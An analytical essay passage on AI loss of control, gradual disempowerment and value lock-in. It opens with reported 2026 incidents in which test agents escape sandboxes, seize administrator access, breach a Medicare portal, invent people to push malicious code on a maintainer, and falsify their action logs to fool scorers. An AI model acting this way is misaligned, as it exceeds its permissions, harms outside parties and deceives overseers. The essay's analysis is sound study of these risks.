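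Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also failed to act on earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. After another alert on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were out again a day later.

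Wiener feared that a machine would act too fast for anyone to step in. In this case, people had a week and a half between the June alert and the escape on 8 July, and they had a working off switch, but they misjudged what they were seeing. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could still shut everything down, though that took several days. It stopped the tests on 20 July and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July it had reported shutting down everything that used the prototype's family of models, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the prototype and its derivatives. It later found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July.

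### An Australian portal, a British test and a sales tool

Another OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on health, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Because the agent was doing ordinary research, the incident is harder to blame on the odd conditions of a hacking test. OpenAI says its own review found no access to patient records.

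This incident went unnoticed for much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, dates the access to 19 June. OpenAI had noted it by 12 August and emailed the Australian side on 10 September, and they read the email the next day. So up to 54 days passed before the company knew, and another 29 before it told anyone in Canberra. OpenAI has since apologised. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that extra monitoring now lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

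The third case involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people or organisations, spread across 10 of those runs. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

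Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35 (about 3%). These percentages are poor guides to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

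AISI had also made such behaviour easier by deliberately giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters, so no agent needed to escape from anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but other agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to follow them. AISI cannot yet say to what extent the agents thought the exercise was fictional.

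The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system, and they ended every run within an hour. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. It had no monitoring that could block an action while it was happening, so it is now building some, and it is restricting internet access during tests.

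Similar incidents have continued since October. WorkOS, which sells software tools to developers, found on 30 October that someone had retrieved customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool. The first access was on 25 October. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that a security researcher later said their AI agent had left its test environment and reached WorkOS by accident. WorkOS cut off public access to the tool. The claim that nobody intended the breach rests on the researcher's account.

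### How reassuring the recoveries are

People regained control each time, and none of these incidents is known to have done lasting damage. Chin and colleagues note that losing control at a low level does not mean losing it at a higher one. In these incidents, OpenAI lost control of some agents and Hugging Face lost control of some servers, but both companies kept running. Someone who expects developers to find a countermeasure for each new failure, as LeCun does, could reasonably cite the summer of 2026 as evidence.

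The organisations that ran the agents are less comfortable. OpenAI describes the intrusion as an outlier that required a rare combination of events. It found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for the public ChatGPT. But it also found that cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the models involved. It advises other organisations to assume that they will soon face more sophisticated attacks of this kind, and that no single safeguard is fully reliable. AISI is more direct about the role of luck, writing that in several of its cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on an alert person and not on a technical barrier that would stop a more capable agent.

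The evidence is also incomplete, because people can report only the incidents that someone noticed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsifications were small, and in every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. But people rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done. If the agents that hid best went undetected, the record of successful recoveries would look much the same.

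The public record is also thin. Manifold Security, which sells protection against such incidents and so has an interest in counting them, had listed 59 by 30 October. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, in Manifold's data, companies took a median of 70 days from an agent's first action to disclose the incident, and fewer than a quarter of the incidents came with a full account of the cause. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst ones. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". The worry is that a more capable model might not be caught, though the incidents since then suggest that there will be more warning shots.

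People have already lost control of AI systems that do not surpass them in general, although only briefly and within a few organisations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that even a limited system can be hard to control if people run it on a large enough scale or connect it to important decisions. If the 2014 article meant that loss of control lay entirely in the future, it was wrong about the timing. None of the incidents comes close to the permanent loss that the article was concerned with.

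### Gradual disempowerment

People might permanently lose control without any break-in. In a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people could gradually lose their influence over society even if every AI system did what its user asked.

The argument begins with why large institutions serve people. They do so partly because people can vote, own property, sign contracts and go to court, but also because institutions need people. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend, so the economy mostly produces things that people want. A state needs taxpayers, and rulers have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, so a government has reason not to treat people too badly. Culture needs people to make songs, stories and beliefs and pass them on, which puts some limit on how harmful a successful idea can be to those who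 hold it.

AI weakens these ties by doing work that people used to do. Suppose that taxes on wages supply 60% of a state's revenue. A strike by half the workforce would cost the government about 30% of its income, which it could hardly ignore. If AI then took over most jobs, taxes on wages might supply only 4% of revenue, with taxes on AI companies supplying most of the rest. The same strike would cost the government 2%. Citizens would have lost most of this leverage over the government, even though the constitution had not changed and no AI had disobeyed anyone.

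This is why alignment does not remove the problem. An aligned AI system might help a manager cut staff, help a ministry process claims without clerks, or help a company that runs a video site produce whatever people watch longest. Each system does what its user wants, but together they could lead to an economy, a state and a culture that can all carry on without people. Nobody asked for that outcome, and no individual is able to refuse it.

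Kulveit and his co-authors add that the three kinds of loss reinforce one another. People can now use one system to correct another, for instance by electing a government that regulates companies. But if wealth comes mostly from AI, whoever holds that wealth can spend it on lobbying and shaping opinion, which weakens voters' ability to make such corrections just when they need it more. Chin and colleagues quote the paper's description of where this could lead, with people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They also note that the paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative if people's share of influence shrinks, even while they grow richer and can do more than before, and absolute if they can do less.

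This argument relies on a mechanism for which the evidence is mixed. States that live on oil revenue, and so depend less on taxing their citizens, are often less democratic than others. But Norway already had a strong parliament and independent courts when it found oil, and it has remained a democracy. A state can apparently also go on serving people whose labour it doesn't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, largely because they vote.

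A defender of the theory could answer that pensioners rely on people who are still needed. Clerks pay out the pensions, judges enforce the law, and most of them have parents and expect to grow old. If AI did those jobs too, the pensioners' protection would depend on the AI's instructions and on who could change them. I think this answer is fair, but it postpones the danger until AI has replaced the officials as well as the workers.

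### Three ways of losing power

"Disempowerment" can mean several things, and some of them are much worse than others. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, meaning that they can get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. The power has to be illegitimate, because a good basketball coach also has power over the players, who accept it and benefit from it.
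- Incapacitation: AI systems undermine people's ability to build a good life, for example to get food and shelter, form friendships or do something they find meaningful.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. No electorate decides the course of events, and no human dictator does either.

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, defined these terms for a takeover in which AI systems actively seize power. He explicitly excluded slower routes, but the definitions are useful there too. A population that lived comfortably on dividends from AI companies but no longer decided anything important would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. A worker who loses a job to AI and has no other income may be close to incapacitated, even though people still run the country. The theory of gradual disempowerment is mainly about disenfranchisement,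 so material comfort would not show that disempowerment hadn't happened.

It is less clear whether AI could dominate people before surpassing them. Bales follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in counting the ability to control people as domination, even if nobody uses it. On that view, an AI system that administered everybody's benefits might dominate the claimants even if it treated them fairly. But if officials could quickly replace the system, they would still hold the power.

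Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to gain enormous power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably. This partly supports the 2014 article's view that the danger of takeover comes from much more advanced machines. It has little bearing on Kulveit's argument, in which people hand over the power themselves.

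### Risks that accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related contrast between two kinds of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. Each harm is survivable, but together they weaken a society's ability to cope, until a shock it would once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

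In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society becomes fragile and breaks down, whereas under the gradual disempowerment Kulveit describes, it could keep running smoothly with people no longer steering it. A government that watched only for signs of breakdown might miss gradual disempowerment.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI can contribute to existential risk without ever reaching human level. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which need not be an existential threat itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push them towards using nuclear or biological weapons.

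To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of such a war is 1% a year and that one in 20 such wars would end in existential catastrophe. The yearly risk is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. If rivalry over AI doubled the chance of war, the risk would rise to 1 in 1,000, even if no AI system did anything unusual. A technology that worsened several such dangers at once could add more risk than in this example.

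Most of their paper traces how AI could have such effects by changing who has power over whom. Believing they are in a race can discourage states from taking safety precautions and make it harder for them to cooperate on anything else. As an example of companies' power over states, they recall that when Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Automatic surveillance gives governments more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them. They also discuss AI's effects on information, since people who can't agree on what is happening will find it hard to respond to a pandemic or a war.

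The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that people could also lose control by responding to an AI's attack before they know who is responsible. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were probably to blame until four days after Hugging Face's public announcement. Nothing worse followed, because the victim was a company and the culprit turned out to be another company, which apologised. If the agents had got into a military network during an international crisis, the victim might have blamed a hostile government and acted on that belief within hours.

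Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their view as a hypothesis. They show that causal routes from existing AI to existential catastrophe are possible, but they don't estimate the probabilities. This is enough to establish that the absence of superintelligence does not imply that AI poses no long-run danger. However, they acknowledge that they leave out almost all of AI's benefits, so they cannot say whether AI makes these dangers worse on balance. For example, an AI system that helped to find a vaccine sooner would reduce one of the risks on their list.

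### Could people correct the drift?

The natural objection to all the slow scenarios is that people would notice and intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the underlying point that handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people while they can still revise the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment requires a further step in which they lose every realistic way of taking the decisions back, and anyone who predicts that outcome needs to explain how the step would happen.

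Several groups could correct a loss of human control. Shareholders could insist that companies using AI keep people in important posts. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, or reserve certain decisions for human officials. Aligned AI could help them. Hardly any citizen has time to read a national budget, but a loyal AI adviser could read it in seconds, explain whom it favours and point out where ordinary people were losing influence. If everyone had such an adviser, citizens might understand their government better than they ever have.

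The main reply is that the competitive pressure Aguirre describes also puts anyone who holds back here at a disadvantage. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply will lose customers to one that doesn't, and its shareholders will tend to sell. For countries, even a small difference in growth adds up over time. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One restricts AI and grows by 2% a year, while the other does not and grows by 5%. After 25 years, the first economy is 1.02<sup>25</sup> ≈ 1.64 times its original size and the second is 1.05<sup>25</sup> ≈ 3.39 times, so the first is less than half the size of the second.

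Loyal advisers do not remove this pressure. An honest adviser to the owner of a small firm would probably recommend automating because competitors are about to, and honest advisers to those competitors would say the same. Each owner gets good advice, but by following it they together produce a result that all of them might have voted against. The advisers could warn them of this too, but the warning wouldn't help unless the owners could also make an agreement that binds them all.

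In the growth figures, the cautious country is still 64% richer than when it started, so its people have lost influence relative to their neighbours but not in absolute terms. They may accept that in order to keep decisions in their own hands. Whether they can keep doing so depends on how the neighbour uses its advantage. If it only sells them cheaper goods, they can hold out indefinitely. If it can threaten them militarily, they may have to follow its example. The argument from competition is therefore strongest for armed forces and companies with thin profit margins, and weaker for courts, schools or local councils, which have no rivals that could put them out of business.

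A government can also bind every competitor within its country at once. Australia has begun to do so after the Medicare incident. Its government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, according to Computertrends. Among other things, these would require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour immediately, and would create a regulator with the power to evaluate models independently and impose penalties. The government plans to put the recommendations into law next year. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome compulsory reporting of breaches by their agents.

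But Australia was responding to a breach with a date, a culprit and an embarrassed company. A slow loss of influence would provide no single event to respond to. Unemployment might rise by half a point in a year, or a ministry might stop replacing clerks who retire, and either would look like ordinary politics. By the time the pattern was clear, the people who wanted to reverse it might have less bargaining power than when it began. The argument that gradual disempowerment is a threat depends heavily on whether people would notice it in time to reverse it, and nobody has good evidence about that.

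Better measurement would help people act earlier. According to Chin and colleagues' summary, the remedies that Kulveit and his co-authors propose include estimating how much influence people have lost, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening that of people. Statisticians already publish some relevant figures, such as the share of national income that goes to wages. A government could also count how often its officials overrule an AI system's recommendations. That number would be harder to interpret, because a falling rate might mean that the system had improved or that the officials had stopped checking.

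## Does it matter in the long run who holds control?

Even if people notice the drift in time and keep control of AI, some of them would hold far more of that control than others. Either a general or an elected assembly might command a superintelligence. According to the 2014 sentence, the long-term impact would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on whether anyone can control AI. The two would govern differently for a while, but the difference would matter in a thousand years only if what they set up could last that long, and very little that past rulers set up has.

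### How values could outlast their founders

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. The paper defines an important feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Because the definition depends on what is likely rather than what is possible, it also covers a policy that a ruler could abandon at any moment but almost certainly never will.

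They argue that AGI could preserve a precise record of an institution's values, pursue those values competently, and prevent anyone from disrupting the institution.

The record would have to contain more than a text. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they would have thought of a technology they never imagined. An AGI could discuss hard cases with an institution's founders at length and then answer on their behalf after they died. The record need not decay either, because a computer can store several copies and go by the majority. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of damage in some period, independently of the others. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is:

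3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With five copies it is about 0.00001. This calculation fails if a single event, such as a meteorite, destroys all the copies at once, so the institution would keep them on different continents.

Carrying out the values is harder. Institutions today rely on people, whose goals differ from the institution's. AGI systems could do all the work instead, but someone would first have to solve the problem of aligning them. Finnveden and his co-authors think lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of that problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and an institution with no rivals could use very slow and expensive checks.

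An aligned system might still change its values as it learned about the world. To guard against this, the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original AI whenever it faced an important decision. It could also give several copies the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions, or have copies that had learned little supervise copies that had learned a lot. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could keep its AI systems from encountering it. A regime that stopped philosophical inquiry could preserve even incoherent values this way.

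For the last step, Finnveden and his co-authors assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Many sites could each hold everything it needed to rebuild itself, so no local disaster would destroy it. It could also assign a loyal AGI to watch each person, at a cost they expect to be a small fraction of a post-AGI economy. They suspect much less surveillance would be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving to settle space on their own.

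They are confident that an institution could preserve its values and fend off rivals, but less certain that its AI systems would never drift. They are especially confident about periods of millions of years on Earth, because a regime could last that long by stopping all change. They put the chance that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20% or more, and they regard alien civilisations as the most likely obstacle.

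Finnveden and his co-authors argue only that lock-in is feasible. They do not claim that it is likely, or that the far future depends heavily on what happens now. Perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution that they could never change. Perhaps most people would come to similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough, in which case it would matter less who began the process. Stability might also arise by default once people stopped ageing and technology stopped advancing. Nor do they regard stability as always bad, since an institution could permanently protect basic rights while leaving everything else open to a vote.

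The argument assumes dominance, which is a large assumption. It therefore shows how a victor could stay in power, but not that anyone would win.

### What a million years requires

A regime with a 1% chance of collapse each year has a 0.99<sup>t</sup> chance of surviving for t years. That chance falls to one half after about 69 years:

t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 69

Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a far lower yearly risk:

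1 − 0.5<sup>1/1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.0000007, or 0.00007%

This is about 14,000 times lower than 1%. Even humanity as a whole may not meet the standard. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an estimate by Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. That averages 0.0001% a year, which is too high even without counting wars or revolutions. An institution that lasted a million years would therefore have to be sturdier than our species is now. They argue that it could be, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, which AI systems running on nuclear power would not need.

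The political risks are much larger. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and his co-authors trace the instability of past regimes to four main causes, and argue that AGI could remove each of them:

- Foreign intervention would end if one government ruled the world.
- The death of leaders would no longer matter if medicine stopped ageing or if AI systems, which don't age, held power.
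- New technologies, such as farming and printing, have often favored new values, but they could not overturn a regime that was already far stronger than everyone else.
- Rebellions usually succeed when soldiers or police let them, and loyal machines would not.

Removing one cause would achieve little. Finnveden and his co-authors mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Small risks roughly add up, so if each of the four causes contributes 0.25 percentage points to a yearly risk of 1%, a regime that eliminated three of them would still have a half-life of only about 277 years. Lock-in for millions of years therefore requires nearly eliminating all four causes at once, which no past regime has come close to doing.

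### From a short reign to a permanent one

These figures are based on a constant yearly risk, but a government could use its time in power to reduce that risk. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his example, the leaders of a world government at first expect to stay in power for 10 years. During that time they find a way to secure another 20 years, during those 20 years they secure another 40, and so on.

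If each period is twice as long as the last, 17 periods are enough to pass a million years. If the government had a 5% chance of falling in each period, its chance of surviving all 17 would be 0.95<sup>17</sup>, or about 42%. If it halved that chance each time, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, its chance of never falling would be about 90%. The leaders therefore wouldn't need a million-year plan at the outset, but they would have to keep finding improvements, and the example doesn't show that they would.

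MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". He means effects that history could easily have avoided, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. He describes several developments that could give people more control over the future:

- **AGI-based institutions.** A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and later reload the original to settle disputes. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.
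- **Immortality.** If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- **Designed successors.** Most new minds will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses. A dictator would have no need to spy on a population designed to agree with him.
- **Self-modification.** A believer might remove their own ability to doubt, perhaps under pressure from neighbours who had already done so.

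Other developments would leave fewer things that could disrupt a settled order. New inventions would stop upsetting society once there was nothing left to invent, and a global power would have no foreign rivals. Even without a global power, borders might stop moving if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space. If nobody could conquer a settled star system, the first groups to arrive could keep theirs indefinitely, so the balance of power at the time of settlement would shape what followed.

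Even without a dictator, a society could lock in its values by designing its successors to share them. MacAskill worries that moral progress may depend on young people growing up to disagree with their parents. A free society might lose that source of progress if it gave each new generation its current opinions.

He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it.

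### How a small lead could become decisive

MacAskill also expects one country or alliance to end up far ahead of the others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse show why this could happen even if every country grew in the same way. Their example depends on faster-than-exponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, as it might if AI systems helped build better AI systems.

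Suppose the size of an economy at time t is e<sup>t²</sup>, where e is about 2.72, and the leader is one unit of time ahead of the follower. The ratio of their sizes is then:

e<sup>(t+1)²</sup> ÷ e<sup>t²</sup> = e<sup>2t+1</sup>

| Time | Follower's economy | Leader's economy | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 times |
| 2 | 55 | 8,100 | About 150 times |
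| 3 | 8,100 | 8.9 million | About 1,100 times |

The follower reaches each size one unit of time after the leader, but the leader's size relative to the follower's keeps growing. With ordinary exponential growth, e<sup>t</sup>, the leader would stay 2.7 times as large. Economic history is therefore a poor guide to how much a lead of a few months would matter during an intelligence explosion.

This is a toy example, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say, and growth of this kind cannot go on forever. If both economies eventually reached the same physical limits, the follower would catch up. The leader could make its lead permanent only by using it before then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to do this, such as buying up scarce minerals, occupying the high seas or space with solar farms, filing patents on an enormous scale, and shaping international rules. A leader 150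 times as large as its rival could also threaten that rival with force. But the follower might steal the leader's AI models or copy its discoveries, which would shorten the time lag that gives the leader its whole advantage.

### Other ways AI could shape the far future

Lasting dominance is only one way in which AI could have effects that persist. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, reviewed the literature for effects that future generations would still feel, roughly a century or more after the decision that caused them. They found five main areas:

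| Area | Possible lasting benefit | Possible lasting harm | Clarke and Whittlestone's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | An end to disease; better energy storage | Engineered pathogens; technology that outpaces regulation | Lasting effects are likely, but they could be good or bad |
| Cooperation and conflict | More credible promises between states | Accidental escalation; weaker nuclear deterrence | Harm is more likely on the current course |
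| Power and inequality | Growth that reduces poverty | Monopolies; a small group that rules the world | Greater concentration than today's is a real possibility |
| Knowledge and problem-solving | Early warning of epidemics; help with reasoning | Mass persuasion; loss of trust in reliable sources | There is more reason for worry than for optimism |
| Values | Less waste on rivalry; faster moral progress | AI systems that take over decisions and pursue the wrong goals | People could gain control over the future or lose it |

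Who controls transformative AI matters most directly for power and values. A group might come to dominate suddenly, as the Spanish conquistadors did in the Americas, or slowly, as Western habits of thought spread because the societies that had them were rich and well armed. The outcome in science also depends partly on who uses the new technology.

On values, Clarke and Whittlestone say that much will depend on whether people solve the alignment problem, who develops powerful AI first, and what they use it for. Both of the 2014 article's questions about control therefore arise in the same area and over the same period. In one of their examples, a police force hands its work to AI systems trained to reduce *reported* crime, and the systems might learn to suppress complaints and mislead the public. Nobody would have chosen that outcome, whoever ran the police. If engineers could train the systems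 to reduce actual crime, the outcome would depend heavily on what the people in charge defined as a crime.

The survey emphasises harms more than benefits, but this may partly reflect what researchers have chosen to study. Clarke and Whittlestone had particular difficulty finding work on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way, and they ask for more research on long-term benefits. Their views on the five areas are also judgements from 2022, not measurements.

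### Would the effects wash out?

Many people doubt that anyone's choices could matter for so long. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, points out that values have always changed between generations, and he expects this to continue with or without AI. He has also argued that software "rots", because programmers keep adapting a large system to new demands until it becomes so hard to change that starting again is easier. An AI built to last a million years might rot in the same way. His 1998 paper on settling space describes a competition in which the colonists who spread fastest predominate, whatever the people who sent them wanted.

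Restarting saved copies partly answers the point about software, because a stored copy does not accumulate patches. But it learns nothing, so it would cope less and less well as the world changed. A regime could solve that problem by preventing change, but this would be safe only if the regime had no competitors. Much of Hanson's case therefore depends on whether competition would continue.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar point, although his own argument relied on lock-in. He wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in human history, and in a 2021 essay he called lock-in a weak point of that case. Advanced technology might end ageing, natural disasters and surprise inventions, but rival societies might keep competing and forcing one another to change.

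Japan shows how this can happen. According to Clarke and Whittlestone, its rulers kept firearms largely out of use for more than 200 years and preserved a social order dominated by the samurai. Isolation made this order very stable, but it ended quickly after an American fleet arrived in 1853 and foreign competition forced Japan to rearm.

People who argue that lock-in could happen describe three ways competition could stop. One power might dominate the world, defence might become so easy that nobody could conquer anyone else, or rival states might sign a treaty and build AI systems to enforce it. MacAskill thinks such a treaty could bind two countries indefinitely if each could inspect the other's military AI and confirm that it would comply. All three are possible but not certain, and a treaty would lock in a compromise rather than one side's values.

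Finnveden and his co-authors reply more generally that if societies have some fixed chance each year of entering a state they will never leave, they will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, half of them would do so within about 693 years. MacAskill similarly compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot. This is a good reason not to infer from past change that change will continue forever. It gives less support to the idea that whoever holds control today will determine the permanent state, because societies might not enter one for another hundred generations.

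MacAskill also accuses some of his opponents of inconsistency. They say that only extinction has predictable long-run effects, yet many of them want to prevent an AI takeover, which would probably replace our civilisation with one of machines. Anyone who thinks that would be worse in the long run is already comparing civilisations by who runs them, and has no obvious reason to refuse the same comparison between a world led by the United States and one led by China. A critic could answer that people differ from one another far less than they differ from machines. MacAskill accepts that this may be true but thinks futures under different human rulers would still vary enormously in value.

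Together, the replies make lock-in plausible if competition ends, but they leave open how likely that is. Plausibility alone is a problem for the 2014 claim, because even a modest chance that a controller's choices would last for millions of years means that who holds control matters in the long run.

### Alignment makes misuse easier

Every method of lock-in by people relies on AI systems that do what those people want. If alignment failed, Finnveden and his co-authors expect that AI systems would probably end up ruling instead. Success has dangers of its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe a choice between two catastrophes. A misaligned AGI might take power from everyone. An aligned one would give its human controllers more power than any technology does today, and they might use it to subjugate everybody else. (By AGI they mean AI that is far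 better than people at all intellectual work, which is close to superintelligence.)

The two dangers need not conflict in principle. Whether alignment allows misuse depends on whose goals the system serves. If it served only a company's directors, they could use it against everyone else. If it served the interests of every being that matters morally, there would be no outsiders left to harm. But somebody has to train the system, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the techniques engineers use to align it with everyone could also realign it with a few. They think three of these approaches are likely to make misuse easier:

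- **Learning from feedback.** People, or another AI model, rate a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. This makes it more helpful and accurate, including for someone who wants to build a weapon. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can remove the refusals.
- **Representation engineering.** Engineers identify patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty or power-seeking, and strengthen or weaken them. The same method can make a model less honest. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which the designers have, as does anyone who steals the model or downloads an open one.
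- **Corrigibility.** Engineers design a system to accept correction from people. Whoever can correct its goals can also replace them with worse ones.

In 2022, Anthropic researchers acknowledged that a form of learning from feedback they had developed makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still describe their conclusion as speculative, because they examined only a few techniques and nobody knows which ones engineers will use for AGI.

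Corrigibility is the most troubling item on the list because it is so close to control itself. A very capable system that resisted misuse would be less dangerous if a tyrant controlled it. But it might also resist an honest operator who had found a mistake in its goals, as an overconfident robot would in the off-switch game.

A related choice is whether an AI should follow someone's present goals or keep following their goals as these change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the first static alignment and the second dynamic alignment. Dynamic alignment makes long and complicated plans for misuse possible. Static alignment makes such plans harder, but the system may become misaligned when its controllers change their minds. A regime that hoped to bind its successors would also want static alignment, because an AI that enforced the founders' constitution would keep doing so even after everyone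 alive had come to regret it.

### Reducing both dangers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for measures that would reduce one danger without increasing the other, and they don't conclude that people should give up on alignment. Among technical approaches, they favor robustness, which makes a system behave reliably even when someone tries to trick it, and AI control, which refers to safeguards meant to work even if the system tries to defeat them. Both can work without giving anyone more precise control over the system's goals.

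They place more hope in governance. Less competition between companies and states would leave more time for precautions of every kind. Governments could require outside experts to assess a system before its release, make developers liable for harm, and require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are. If one of these measures would help prevent an AI takeover, there is no clear reason to expect it to make misuse more likely.

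That seems right for liability and outside assessment, but the effect of reducing competition depends on how it happens. Countries could slow down together, or one project could absorb or defeat the others. Both would end the race and allow more time for safety work, but the second would give one project all the power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a similar conflict over publishing the internal parameters of powerful models. Publishing them gives criminals access, while keeping them secret limits access to a few companies or governments.

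Separating the power to stop a system from the power to redirect it might also help. Stopping a system is much less dangerous than redirecting it, so the same people don't need both powers, and a system can be easy to stop without being easy to abuse. Suppose five officials each have an independent 10% chance of wanting to abuse a system. If any one of them could redirect it, the chance that at least one would want to do so for a bad purpose would be 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. If all five had to agree to redirect it, the chance that they would all want to abuse it would be 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000. Any one of them could still have the right to stop it. Real officials influence and appoint one another, so the true figure would be much higher than 1 in 100,000, and an official could also misuse the power to stop the system.

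### Why controllability raises the stakes

Simple arithmetic shows what success in controlling AI would do to the question of who controls it. Let *p* be the chance that people can control very advanced AI, and *q* the chance that the controller's choices last. Suppose two possible controllers would produce futures worth V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> if their choices did last. If the choice between them makes no difference when control fails or its effects wash out, then the expected long-run difference between the two is:

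*p* × *q* × (V<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose the futures are worth 90 and 30 on some scale, and *q* is one half. If there is only a 10% chance that people can control AI, the choice of controller is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 points. If researchers raise that chance to 90%, the choice is worth 27 points, nine times as much, even though the two controllers haven't changed.

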